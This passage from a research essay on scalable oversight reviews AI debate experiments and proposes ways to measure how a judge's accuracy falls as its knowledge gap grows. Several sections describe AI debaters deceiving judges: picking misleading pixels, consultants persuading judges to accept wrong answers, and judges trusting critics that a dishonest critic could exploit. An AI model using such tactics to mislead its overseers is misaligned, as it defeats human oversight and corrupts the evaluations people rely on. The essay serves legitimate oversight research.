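The floor should be 50% for an unaided judge answering balanced yes/no questions. Under debate it could be higher if the debaters keep passing on useful facts however large the gap, or lower if the dishonest debater usually wins. The experimenter should therefore estimate the floor for each protocol, which requires measurements at gaps large enough that the curve has flattened out. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* compares curves with and without extra parameters like this one, using criteria that penalise complexity.

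Resampling also gives the uncertainty of the whole curve. The program draws worlds at random with replacement, keeps all the settings for each world together, and refits the curve. It does this at least 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the fitted curves form a band around the estimate. The same procedure gives an interval for the gap at which accuracy falls to 75%, a common threshold in perception research. With a floor of 50%, a ceiling of 95%, a = 4 and b = 1, that gap is about 2.4 facts. The published curve should stop at the largest gap measured, because predicting accuracy beyond it requires further assumptions.

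This formula can only produce a curve that falls or rises throughout, so it would hide any reversal. The fictional-continent experiment found that a little checking can be worse than none, so a reversal is possible. Suppose accuracy at five increasing gaps is 95%, 84%, 88%, 79% and 66%. The fitted curve would pass between the second and third points, and their distance from it would look like noise. The four-point rise would be barely more than one standard error with 200 independent judgments at each setting, but nearly three with 1,250, which would deserve an explanation.

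Before relying on a smooth curve, the experimenter should plot the accuracy at each setting and test whether these separate accuracies fit the data significantly better than the curve does. Five settings are enough for this test, because a curve with a measured floor and ceiling has only two free parameters. Comparing neighbouring settings question by question, with a correction for multiple comparisons, can show where a reversal occurs. No test can detect a dip between two settings, so the settings should be close together where accuracy changes fastest.

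### Human and model judges

Human judges are expensive. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. At that base rate, 1,250 judgments at each of five settings would cost about $28,000 per protocol, before bonuses and platform fees. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 candidates to find their 68 judges, whose tasks took about 11 minutes each. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* reports 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 by models. In one of its debate conditions, the 95% interval for human accuracy ran from 49% to 67%, too wide to show a five-point change in accuracy from one setting to the next.

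Human judges also learn during an experiment. Michael and colleagues told judges the correct answer after each debate to find out how well experienced judges could do. Across a series of generated worlds, this feedback would also teach them how the generator works. If the gaps grew from one session to the next, this learning could hide part of the fall in accuracy. Experimenters should therefore present the gap sizes in random order and include the session number in the analysis.

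As with the reference runs, nobody should judge the same question twice. For this reason, each of the seven pilot experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* needed new questions. Michael and colleagues let each judge answer only one question per story. The same limit here would stop judges from carrying facts from one question about a world to the next.

Tired or careless judges also introduce error, probably more so in larger worlds. Liu and colleagues gave each person a practice round and one debate, then excluded 31 of 400 for failing a question about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) describes keeping only the better half of 32 pilot judges. Such selection reduces noise, but the resulting curve describes careful judges, not typical ones. The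 same exclusion rule has to apply at every gap size, or the remaining judges may be better at some gap sizes than at others.

A model judge that starts each question with an empty context has no learning or fatigue effects, so it can answer the same question at every setting. But thousands of its judgments may share one model's quirks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used three models to rate whether answers were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average score, and adding test items doesn't reduce that part. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. However, *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that changing the prompt's format moved scores by more than five points in one of the pairings it tested. A small pilot with several models and prompts can show whether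 the model or the prompt matters more for a given generator.

Model judges can't simply replace people, since debates that help people don't always help models. With a limited budget, it is probably best to run several model judges over the whole series first. The experimenter can then recruit people for three settings: one with nothing hidden, one where the models' accuracy falls fastest, and one where it has levelled off.

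## What the existing experiments found

No one has published an oversight curve for a generated world. The closest evidence comes from experiments that varied how much of the hidden information could reach the judge, either by letting debaters reveal four or six pixels of an image or by letting the judge check between zero and twenty claims about a fictional continent.

### The 2018 image debate

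Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each debater named a digit, and the two then took turns showing the judge one pixel from the pen stroke. A debater couldn't lie about a pixel, but it could pick pixels that made a 4 look like a 9. The judge had already learned to recognise digits from random pixels. A debater won if the judge rated its digit as more likely than its opponent's. The debaters needed no training, because a search program chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations of the game with full access to the judge.

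| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, claims fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the claims were fixed in advance, the researchers played nine games per image, one for each wrong digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. The last column is therefore comparable with the first, where the judge has to pick the right digit out of ten.

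Much of the gain from debate came from making the debaters commit to a digit before seeing the pixels. This accounted for 25.5 of the 37 points that debate added with four pixels, and about half of the gain with six. Without that commitment, a lying debater can wait to see which pixels are revealed and then choose the wrong digit that best fits them. A yes/no question about a generated world prevents this because it has only one wrong answer.

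The order of play mattered too. With four pixels and no fixed claims, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. Fixing the claims reduced this difference to about three points.

Most of the successful lies claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters were not allowed to reveal black pixels. Without that rule, an honest debater could disprove a false 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white. The same problem could arise in a generated world if debaters could quote its facts but could not show that something is absent. An honest debater could then prove that Tolm is one of Peska's pupils, but not that Peska has only three pupils.

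Two settings are too few to establish a curve, since curves of almost any shape can pass through two points. The number of pixels also changes how much the debate can convey, not the knowledge gap before it. That gap is the same at both settings, because the debaters see the whole image and the judge starts with nothing. The researchers also trained a separate judge for each number of pixels, so the two settings differ in their judges too.

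The results also don't include the accuracy of a judge who sees the whole image. In a later version of the experiment, a classifier given the full image was right 99.2% of the time. If the same held in 2018, and a judge shown random pixels counts as the judge working alone, debate would have recovered about the same share of the gap in accuracy between the two at both settings, 0.72 with four pixels and 0.74 with six.

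### The same game with a single agent

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it can't show whether two opposing agents do better than one. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* adds consultancy, which uses a single agent. The judge sees four of an image's 36 square cells. With random cells, the judge is right about 61% of the time on MNIST. An agent that honestly picked the four most convincing cells could raise this to 99%, so four cells can give the judge almost all the information it needs.

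The researchers began with a judge trained on random cells, as in 2018, and varied how hard the agents tried to win. Each agent chose its moves at random from a group of its better ones, and the researchers changed the size of that group. The harder the consultant tried, the less often it claimed the right class. Its accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images, because it found unusual combinations of cells that misled the judge.

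Debate lost much less accuracy. When both agents played as well as possible, its accuracy was between 4 points lower and 2 points higher than when they revealed cells at random. But even at its best, debate beat a simple average of the judge's ratings over random cells by less than 3 points.

The researchers then trained judges on the cells that each protocol produced. On MNIST, these judges scored 95.8% after consultancy and at most 92.3% after debate. When the judge could also see which digits the agents claimed, the best scores were 94.4% after consultancy and 94.1% after debate. Debate seems to have protected an unprepared judge from manipulation, but a judge trained for the protocol did just as well with one agent. The large gains of 2018 are therefore weak evidence for debate specifically.

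The researchers don't rule out a larger advantage in other settings. Random cells of these images are already informative, whereas random lines from a book rarely answer a specific question. Generated worlds are more like books in this respect. In a world of four hundred villages, four random facts would almost never include the ones that determine who receives Ormel's grain tax, so averaging over random evidence would leave the judge guessing.

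This work does produce a graded curve, but it varies the strength of the agents and shows the judge four cells at every point.

### The debates about fictional continents

The experiment with fictional continents comes closer to a generated world. A collaborator of Jack Maiorino, a machine learning practitioner, ran it in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the three descriptions, which cover political systems, historical events and unresolved problems. Each of the 106 questions came with a right answer, a plausible wrong one and a suggested line of argument for the wrong one.

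One question is whether the Keth Blockade strengthened or weakened the economy of the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The right answer is that it strengthened the Compact, which learned to smelt iron while the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer is that it weakened the Compact, which lost its supply of tin while the Confederacy kept control of the passes.

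Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read the description and argued for opposing answers over three rounds. They debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge was either the same 70B model or a smaller one with 8 billion parameters. After reading a debate, the judge could send a limited number of queries to an oracle, another copy of the 70B model with access to the description. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

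| Queries allowed | Against the 70B judge | Against the 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The larger judge made more than four times as many errors with one query as with none. The smaller judge also made more errors with queries than without at every query limit tested, though the increase from zero queries to one was less than one standard error.

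The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without queries and wrong with them, and found two patterns. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge asked the oracle to check a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle rejected it. One judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text records the payment and mentions no dispute, but the oracle answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable over a detail.

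In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, it had checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. In the blockade debate, for example, a judge might ask whether the Confederacy kept control of the passes. A "yes" would make the dishonest debater look trustworthy but would not help show which economy gained. The smaller judge therefore chose its queries badly and drew the wrong conclusion from the answers.

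Irving and colleagues had suggested a game in which the debaters choose what to check. Two people see a photograph and debate whether it shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, but each debater may reveal one pixel. If one says that a green spot is the cat's eye, the other has to admit it or invent another explanation, such as a blade of grass. The first can reply that grass would continue above or below the spot. The argument narrows until a single pixel can settle it. The researchers found lying extremely difficult when they played informally, but they ran no formal test. In the fictional-continent debates, the judge had to choose what to check, although it knew the least about the world. An experiment in a generated world could compare the two arrangements by giving the same number of queries either to the judge or to the debaters.

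### How far the first result can be trusted

The 318 judgments at each query limit provide less information than 318 independent judgments would, because they come from 106 questions about only three worlds, and three debates on one question tend to go the same way. The cell for 20 queries has only 39 judgments. If the dishonest debater still won 5.3% of the time, as it did with five queries, 39 independent debates would contain no dishonest wins about 12% of the time, so the apparent return to perfect accuracy could be luck. The clues in the model-written answers may also explain some of the larger judge's success without queries.

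A more basic limit of the table is that it covers only one size of knowledge gap. More queries let the judge verify more, but the debaters' knowledge and the judge's initial ignorance stayed the same. The follow-up proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects, described the result as a U-shaped accuracy curve, which shows how much checking helps at that one gap size. To find out whether checking helps more as the gap grows, an experimenter would have to repeat the experiment in worlds of several sizes or depths.

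### The follow-up

Maiorino received a $10,000 grant to repeat and extend the experiment, and posted the results in a series of updates. An initial audit of the code found two serious bugs. The software had recorded every reply of "not addressed" as "no", and it had garbled almost every query before it reached the oracle. He and his collaborator then withdrew their conclusions about why checking did harm. The "no" about the Directorate's penalty is what the recording bug would produce, since the text doesn't address whether there was a dispute.

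The harm shrank but did not disappear. Each row of the table compares judges who could make a few queries with judges who could make none.

| Experiment | Queries | Increase in judge error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debates, with the bugs | a few | 7.2 | 4.6 to 10.2 |
| Same debates, bugs fixed | a few | 3.4 | 1.3 to 5.9 |
| New debates, same three worlds | 2 | 3.9 | 2.2 to 5.7 |
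| Those new debates, judged again | 1 | 3.8 | 1.8 to 5.8 |
| New worlds, recent frontier models | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.1 |

After the bugs were fixed, the recovery at larger numbers of queries, which had formed the second half of the U shape, also disappeared. Extra turns that carried no information raised the judge's error by 1.6 points, so some of the harm did not come from the oracle's answers. When the researchers gave a fresh judge the same queries and answers as a plain table, much of the harm disappeared. They suspect that the back-and-forth, or a judge's commitment to its own earlier questions, explains part of the harm.

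The original debates were also flawed because each debater knew in advance what its opponent would argue. The researchers therefore generated new debates for the third row and collected 22,140 judgments. They later discovered that the software had never swapped the positions of the two answers, so both copies of every judgment showed the right answer in the same place. Their corrected estimate is 4.6 points. Satoshi Kawasaki, a reader who checked the published code with the help of AI assistants, pointed out that this averages two very different figures, 1.4 points when the right answer was in one position and 7.7 when it was in the other. Maiorino acknowledges that the interval doesn't cover the uncertainty from the missing swaps.

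The last experiment used only recent models. According to the final update on Manifund, the researchers had set a rule in advance to stop if judges made errors on fewer than 10% of questions without any queries, since there would be too few errors to show a pattern. The error rate was below that threshold, and two rounds of harder questions did not help because the remaining errors came from ambiguous questions. The researchers continued with a stronger model on the dishonest side, which they report as a change of plan. Claude Sonnet 5.5 argued for the right answer and Claude Fable 5.1 for the wrong one on 1,070 questions. Seven judge models then read every debate under six conditions.

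| What the judge had | Judge error |
|---|---|
| Debate, no queries | 4.34% |
| Debate, 1 query | 5.11% |
| Debate, 2 queries | 4.55% |
| Debate, 6 queries | 4.29% |
| Debate and the full description | 2.41% |
| The full description, no debate | 0.59% |

Six of the seven judges made more errors with one query than with none. The increase with two queries was too small to confirm. Without queries, one weak judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 21% of the questions wrong and made about 70% of all the errors. The other six judges each got between 0.2% and 2.9% wrong.

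Even the small increase with one query is uncertain. A classifier was supposed to block queries that just asked the oracle for the answer, but it let some through. In an audit of 840 sessions, about one in ten admitted queries broke this rule or might have. If such queries changed the verdict in only about 0.25% of sessions, the increase could disappear. Maiorino calls the increase suggestive and had not yet published the full report and data.

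He concludes that a little checking can hurt judges, mostly weak ones. The decline from 7 points to less than one is consistent with that conclusion, but the worlds, questions, debaters, judges and oracle all changed between the first experiment and the last. An experimenter could test the conclusion more directly by giving weak and strong judges the same debates and reporting the effect of a query for each.

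The last two rows of the table may matter more for a future oversight curve. They include the fully informed judge that the original experiment lacked, and they show that reading a debate made this judge worse. None of the six conditions tests a judge with neither the description nor a debate, so nobody can calculate what fraction of the gap debate recovered. Debate without queries would have recovered 0.92 of the gap if that untested judge could only guess, but 0.60 if clues in the answers already let it score 90%.

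Judges made so few errors that the results would barely have shown the effect of a change in the knowledge gap. In a generated world, the researchers could have lengthened the chain of facts needed to reach each answer until judges began to fail, without making the questions ambiguous.

### Tasks whose size can be set

Debate theory does predict that the judge's work grows very slowly with the size of the problem, as long as both debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes below some large number. Alice, one of the debaters, states the count for the whole range and for its lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob, the other debater, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. With a range of a million, about twenty splits reduce the dispute to a single number, and the judge only has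 to check whether it is prime. A range of a billion needs about thirty splits.

The same method would work in the world of 40 people. Suppose the debaters disagree about who is at the end of a chain of sixteen mentors. Each names the person at the eighth link. If the names match, the disagreement is in the second half of the chain, and otherwise it is in the first. After four such steps they disagree about one person's mentor, and a single query settles it. An experiment could raise the rule depth from four to eight, sixteen and thirty-two and test whether one extra step per doubling keeps the judge's accuracy constant. Accuracy could still fall if debaters make mistakes along the chain, or if the judge loses track of what they have agreed.

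Earlier experiments on problems of this kind measured other things. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, trained networks on algorithmic tasks such as finding the shortest path through a graph. The training signal came from an expert that could only break a question into easier ones and combine the answers. This method, amplification, is closely related to debate, but no judge chose between competing answers. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to point out flaws in summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Those people could read the original text, so no facts were available only to the models.

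*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) comes close to producing the missing plot. It reuses the image game, with a judge like the one from 2018 classifying many partial views of the same digit. A larger computation then reports whether a majority of the views support a given digit. The researchers vary the number of views, which sets the size of the problem much as a generation parameter would. But they measure how much work it takes to verify the computation, not how often a judge with limited information reaches the right answer.

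Other debate research has used existing problem sets and run into unreliable answer labels, a difficulty that generated worlds avoid. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tried many datasets before settling on five, including programming contests and olympiad mathematics. It found that machine-produced labels were often wrong, which is a serious problem when the judge has to decide whether an answer is correct.

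Cost probably hasn't prevented an experiment with a generation parameter. The main run of Maiorino's last experiment used seven judges and six conditions for each question, and cost $3,246 for about 45,000 judgments, or roughly seven cents each. It was cheap partly because every judge read the same debates under several conditions. An experiment measuring an oversight curve can also reuse debates if the debaters don't know which facts the judge lacks. One debate about Ilvan's mentor's mentor could then be shown to judges who are missing 5, 10, 20 or 40 facts, and only the judging would have to be repeated.

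## Whether missing facts can stand in for weaker reasoning

An oversight curve describes a judge who could answer the question if given the missing facts. Kenton and colleagues object that superhuman systems will probably differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning and in creativity, as well as in knowledge. They argue that the gap between judge and debaters in an experiment should ideally come from several abilities. If they are right, an experiment in which the judge lacks only facts is too narrow a test.

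A judge who is missing facts needs different help from one who reasons less well. A judge who doesn't know Peska's guild can answer once given that fact. A judge who has all 120 facts about the world of 40 people, but loses track halfway along a chain of sixteen mentors, needs somebody to lay out the chain and must also be able to check it. The judge without the fact can see the blank in the table and knows to be careful, while a judge who has made a mistake in reasoning may be sure of the wrong answer.

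### When the judge cannot read the text

Some of the clearest results for a knowledge gap come from a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues. They recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges, so people in the two roles had similar ability and differed mainly in that only the debaters had read the story. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If a judge working alone could only have guessed, and the best achievable score was 92.5%, debate closed about 0.80 of the gap between guessing and that best score, and consultancy closed 0.56.

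Debate achieved this even though judges saw less of the story, an average of 3.5% in a debate compared with 5.8% in a consultancy, so the opposing debater must have contributed something besides facts. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to support everything with quotations.

When GPT-4 argued in place of the people, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 debated poorly and often repeated its quotations. Judges also rejected 87% of the wrong answers it defended as a consultant, compared with 60% for human consultants.

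Missing facts don't explain all the errors even in this experiment. In 38% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models as judges, on three sets of questions about articles that only the debaters could read. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. Three of the four judge models did better after a debate than they did alone or after a consultancy. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better after a debate than it did alone.

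Kenton and colleagues also point to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where, on story questions, judges who saw only the verified quotations seem to have done better than judges who also saw the arguments. In that case the debaters were useful mainly for finding the right passages. This result is the best evidence that an experiment with a hidden text can measure how well debaters search rather than how well the judge weighs an argument, although the human debates, in which judges did better with less text, are evidence against this.

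### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested the same four judges on questions in mathematics, programming, logic and general knowledge, where judge and debaters had the same material. Debate still beat consultancy, but consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant is assigned an answer. Only GPT-3.5 clearly did better with debate than when answering alone (p = 0.037). The difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 could easily have been chance (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did better without debate.

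Stronger debaters made judges more accurate when the article was hidden, but made little difference when judges could see everything. Asking judges to reason step by step tended to lower their accuracy. The researchers suspect that weak judges relied on their own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate.

The hidden and visible tests mostly used different questions, which may explain some of the contrast between their results. One set of graduate-level science questions appeared in both, but the debaters had an expert's explanation of the answer in the hidden version and nobody had it in the visible one. Because the debaters' knowledge changed along with the judge's handicap, this set doesn't settle whether debate mainly supplies facts and does little for reasoning.

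Newer models have produced better results when the judge can see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a strong model propose a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of the model acted as a critic, deciding whether to agree and explaining why. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the exchange, and decided whether the solution was right. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which had no critic.

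Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points of macro-F1 on a 100-point scale. Macro-F1 averages a judge's F1 on right solutions and its F1 on wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Most of the gain came from rejecting more wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

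In one pairing, Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and Pro solved 62.5%. After a debate, Flash's verdicts scored 0.91. Checking a proposed pattern against a puzzle's examples is presumably much easier than finding the pattern, and a critic can direct the judge to the square that doesn't fit.

A June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* added mathematics problems, mostly of olympiad difficulty. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight combinations of task and models, with a column for judges who saw the solution and no further argument.

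| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
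| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

In mathematics, debate beat consultancy by about 15 points for the larger Qwen pair and 6 for the gpt-oss pair. The researchers count both as successes and the smaller Qwen pair as a failure. But much of debate's advantage here came from avoiding the harm that consultancy did. All three judges did worse after consultancy than with the solution alone, because a model defending its own wrong answer persuaded them to accept it. Compared with the solution alone, debate raised the larger Qwen judge's score by 5 points, left the gpt-oss judge's score unchanged and lowered the smaller Qwen judge's score by 5.

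Plain accuracy also rose less than macro-F1. Debate was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than consultancy for the larger Qwen pair in mathematics, and about 11 points more accurate for both pairs on the logic puzzles.

In the original paper, which had only five pairings, the researchers hypothesise that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. In the pairings where debate failed, judges mostly summarised the critic's argument, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check it.

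The June update casts some doubt on the second condition. On one measure, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some drop is expected, because problems that defeat the critic are probably harder for the judge too. But the researchers think the judges were probably accepting the critic's verdict without checking it much of the time. If so, the judge reached better verdicts without reasoning any better, and a dishonest critic could exploit that trust. These critics had no incentive to be dishonest, since they chose their own side. One reader objected that the method therefore isn't adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed.

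The 2026 results overturn the simple reading of the 2024 ones. Help from a stronger model can narrow a capability gap even when no facts are missing. But whether it does depends on what the judge can do with the help, and experiments that only hide facts from capable judges don't test this.

### People and weaker models on the same debates

In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* directly compared the two main types of judge, using people recruited online who had no particular expertise and eight weaker language models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, over three rounds. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

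| Judge | Protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| 80 people | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

About 21% of the people who read a debate switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. But the debate group's starting accuracy was well below the 48.5% average for all the human judges. Measured from that average, its gain would be 9 points instead of 16, so luck may explain part of it.

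The researchers think debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. The language models had probably seen most of the facts in training, so they had little left to learn, whereas the people were close to guessing. This fits the older results with hidden texts. But it doesn't explain the result for Gemma-3-4B, a small model that knew less than GPT-5.2 at the start and should have gained more. Its score fell 25 points, to slightly below chance. Its weaker reasoning may explain the drop, or it may cope badly with long transcripts.

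The researchers deliberately chose a design that makes it hard to separate these explanations. They argue for combining several sources of asymmetry: people without expertise, models with lower benchmark scores, and a direct measurement of what each judge believed before the debate. They point out that a system more capable than its overseers would also be more persuasive, which hiding a text doesn't reproduce. Because every way of creating the gap is an imperfect substitute, they prefer a broad one.

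A broad gap is more realistic but makes the result harder to interpret. People and Gemma-3-4B differ in knowledge, reasoning, patience and experience of reading arguments, and any of these could account for the 41-point difference between their changes in accuracy. The researchers suggest that debate may work best at intermediate gaps, but they call this tentative because they did not vary the gap directly.

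### The case for a gap made only of facts

When experimenters hide facts from a judge, they can score it exactly, and any difference between its accuracy with and without those facts is due to the missing facts. They can't vary reasoning in the same way. They can choose another judge with a lower benchmark score, but they can't reduce one judge's reasoning ability by a set amount.

Knowledge gaps will also be common in practice. A coding agent may have read 3,000 files when the engineer who approves its work has read 20. A model reviewing documents for a lawsuit has read every email, while the lawyer has read a summary. These overseers could follow any single step of the model's reasoning, but they lack the time to read what it has read, much like the judges in the story debates.

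Kenton and colleagues doubt that real overseers will have anything like the software that confirmed quotations in those debates. Overseers do have an equivalent for code and emails, since anyone can check whether a line is in a file. It is less clear what could do this checking when a model bases a medical judgment on patterns in millions of records.

Another reason to start with missing facts is that an able judge can still follow the structure of an argument without them. *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes the hope that a judge might sometimes need only to evaluate this logical structure, even if the claims in the argument are too complicated to weigh. Hiding facts from an able judge tests this hope under favourable conditions, whereas weakening the judge's reasoning impairs the ability that the hope relies on.

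### Reasoning gaps in a world without hidden facts

A generator can also produce a reasoning gap by lengthening the chain of facts. The logic problems that Kenton and colleagues used are a small example. A program generates statements, such as "Fae is a cat", and a question about whether a conclusion follows from them, such as "Fae is not herbivorous". The judge chooses between the correct chain of reasoning and a copy in which the program has negated the statements.

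The researchers read twelve debates on these problems in which the judge picked the wrong answer. In eleven, the judge made a logical error, and in the twelfth the honest debater argued badly. The honest debater often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on it. By contrast, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, only one of twelve failures came from a logical error, and six came from ambiguous questions.

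These cases show that a judge can make mistakes even when it has every fact and a correct objection. They don't show what happens when debaters reason better than the judge, because the judge and both debaters were the same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Twelve failures of a 2024 model are also too few to say how common such errors are.

A capability gap requires a judge who makes more mistakes per step than the informed model. In the simple model used earlier, a judge who has every fact and gets each step right 97% of the time reaches the right answer 94% of the time on four-step chains and 69% on 32-step chains. An informed model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time would reach it 99% and 93% of the time on the same chains. Lengthening the chain widens the difference from 5 points to 24 without hiding any facts from the judge.

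Rule depth therefore allows a direct test of whether missing facts can stand in for weaker reasoning. The experimenter sets up two conditions in which this judge, working alone, is right 70% of the time:

- questions that need 4 facts, with 18% of all facts hidden at random;
- questions that need 30 facts, with nothing hidden.

Both debaters receive the solver's derivation, so they know the answer in either condition. If debate raises the judge's score to about 85% in both, a curve measured with hidden facts would be a fair guide to the reasoning problem. The curve would be misleading if debate raised the first score to 90% but the second only to 73%. Arguments about 30 facts will be longer, so the experimenter should set a word limit that leaves enough room for them. Otherwise, the limit could cause the difference in scores.

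Long chains still represent only part of Kenton and colleagues' objection. Each step is as easy as the one before, so a patient judge with pencil and paper could finish. The objection also mentions creativity, and adding more mentors to a chain doesn't make a question require a new idea.

### Crossing hidden facts with judge strength

An experimenter can also study the two gaps together in a grid. One axis is the number of necessary facts missing from the judge's copy, say zero, one, two and four, on questions that all need eight. The other is the judge's strength, which the experimenter could vary by using four models of different sizes from one family. Every judge reads the same debates about the same questions.

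Existing experiments cover parts of this grid. Kenton and colleagues used four judges and both hidden and visible material, but no judge saw an article together with a debate about it. The first fictional-continent experiment used a large and a small judge, but only one size of knowledge gap.

In a generated world, unlike in the October 2026 comparison, a larger model can't start with an advantage in knowledge, because none of the judges has read anything about Peska. A judge's score with every fact and no debate therefore measures how well it reasons about this kind of question, which makes it a better measure of strength here than a general benchmark. The ratings that Engels and colleagues gave to models as overseers offer a more general scale. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises their results as showing that debate was the most successful of four games at a fixed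 difference in rating, and that success fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger. But the version of debate that Engels and colleagues used assumes that both debaters actually argue against each other.

Since every judge working alone has to guess once a necessary fact is missing, the useful comparisons are between accuracies after the debate.

| Pattern after the debate | What it would mean |
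|---|---|
| Debate improves on the judge alone when facts are missing, and not when none are | Debate delivers facts and doesn't improve the judge's reasoning |
| Weak and strong judges score about the same when facts are missing | The facts that debaters reveal settle the question, and the judge's ability hardly matters |
| Each missing fact costs weak and strong judges equally | The handicaps add up, and researchers can measure them separately |
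| Each missing fact costs weak judges more | The handicaps compound, and a curve from an able judge is too optimistic for a weaker one |
| Only judges of middling strength gain | The weakest can't use the arguments, and the strongest don't need them |

Suppose a strong judge scores 96%, 94%, 92% and 88% as the number of missing facts rises from zero to four. If a weak judge scores 86%, 84%, 82% and 78%, its curve is the same but ten points lower, and an experimenter could measure the curve with one model and shift it to fit another. If the weak judge instead scores 86%, 80%, 72% and 60%, its accuracy falls much faster, and the experimenter could not have predicted this by testing the strong judge with facts hidden and the weak judge with facts visible. The second case, where missing facts and weak reasoning compound, seems more likely, because a judge who lacks more facts has to assess more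 of the debaters' claims, and a weak reasoner can go wrong on each one. The 2024 results with Gemma 7B are consistent with this, since it was the only judge that debate failed to help when the article was hidden.

Scores near 100% can make handicaps appear to compound when they don't. A fall from 95% to 90% is 5 points and a fall from 75% to 60% is 15, but both roughly halve the odds of a right answer (from 19:1 to 9:1 and from 3:1 to 1.5:1). The experimenter should decide before the experiment whether to compare percentages or odds, and preferably choose a rule depth at which even the strong judge makes some mistakes.

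Telling these patterns apart requires comparing two differences, and the gap between them has twice the variance of a single difference. Detecting a five-point effect would therefore take about 2,500 independent judgments in each of the sixteen cells, instead of 1,250. Model judges would cost about $2,800 in total, at the seven cents per judgment of Maiorino's last experiment. People could then judge a few of the cells, such as those with no missing facts and those with two, to test whether a weak model is a reasonable substitute for a person. The October 2026 results give good reason to doubt that it is.

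## Predicting accuracy at gaps larger than those measured

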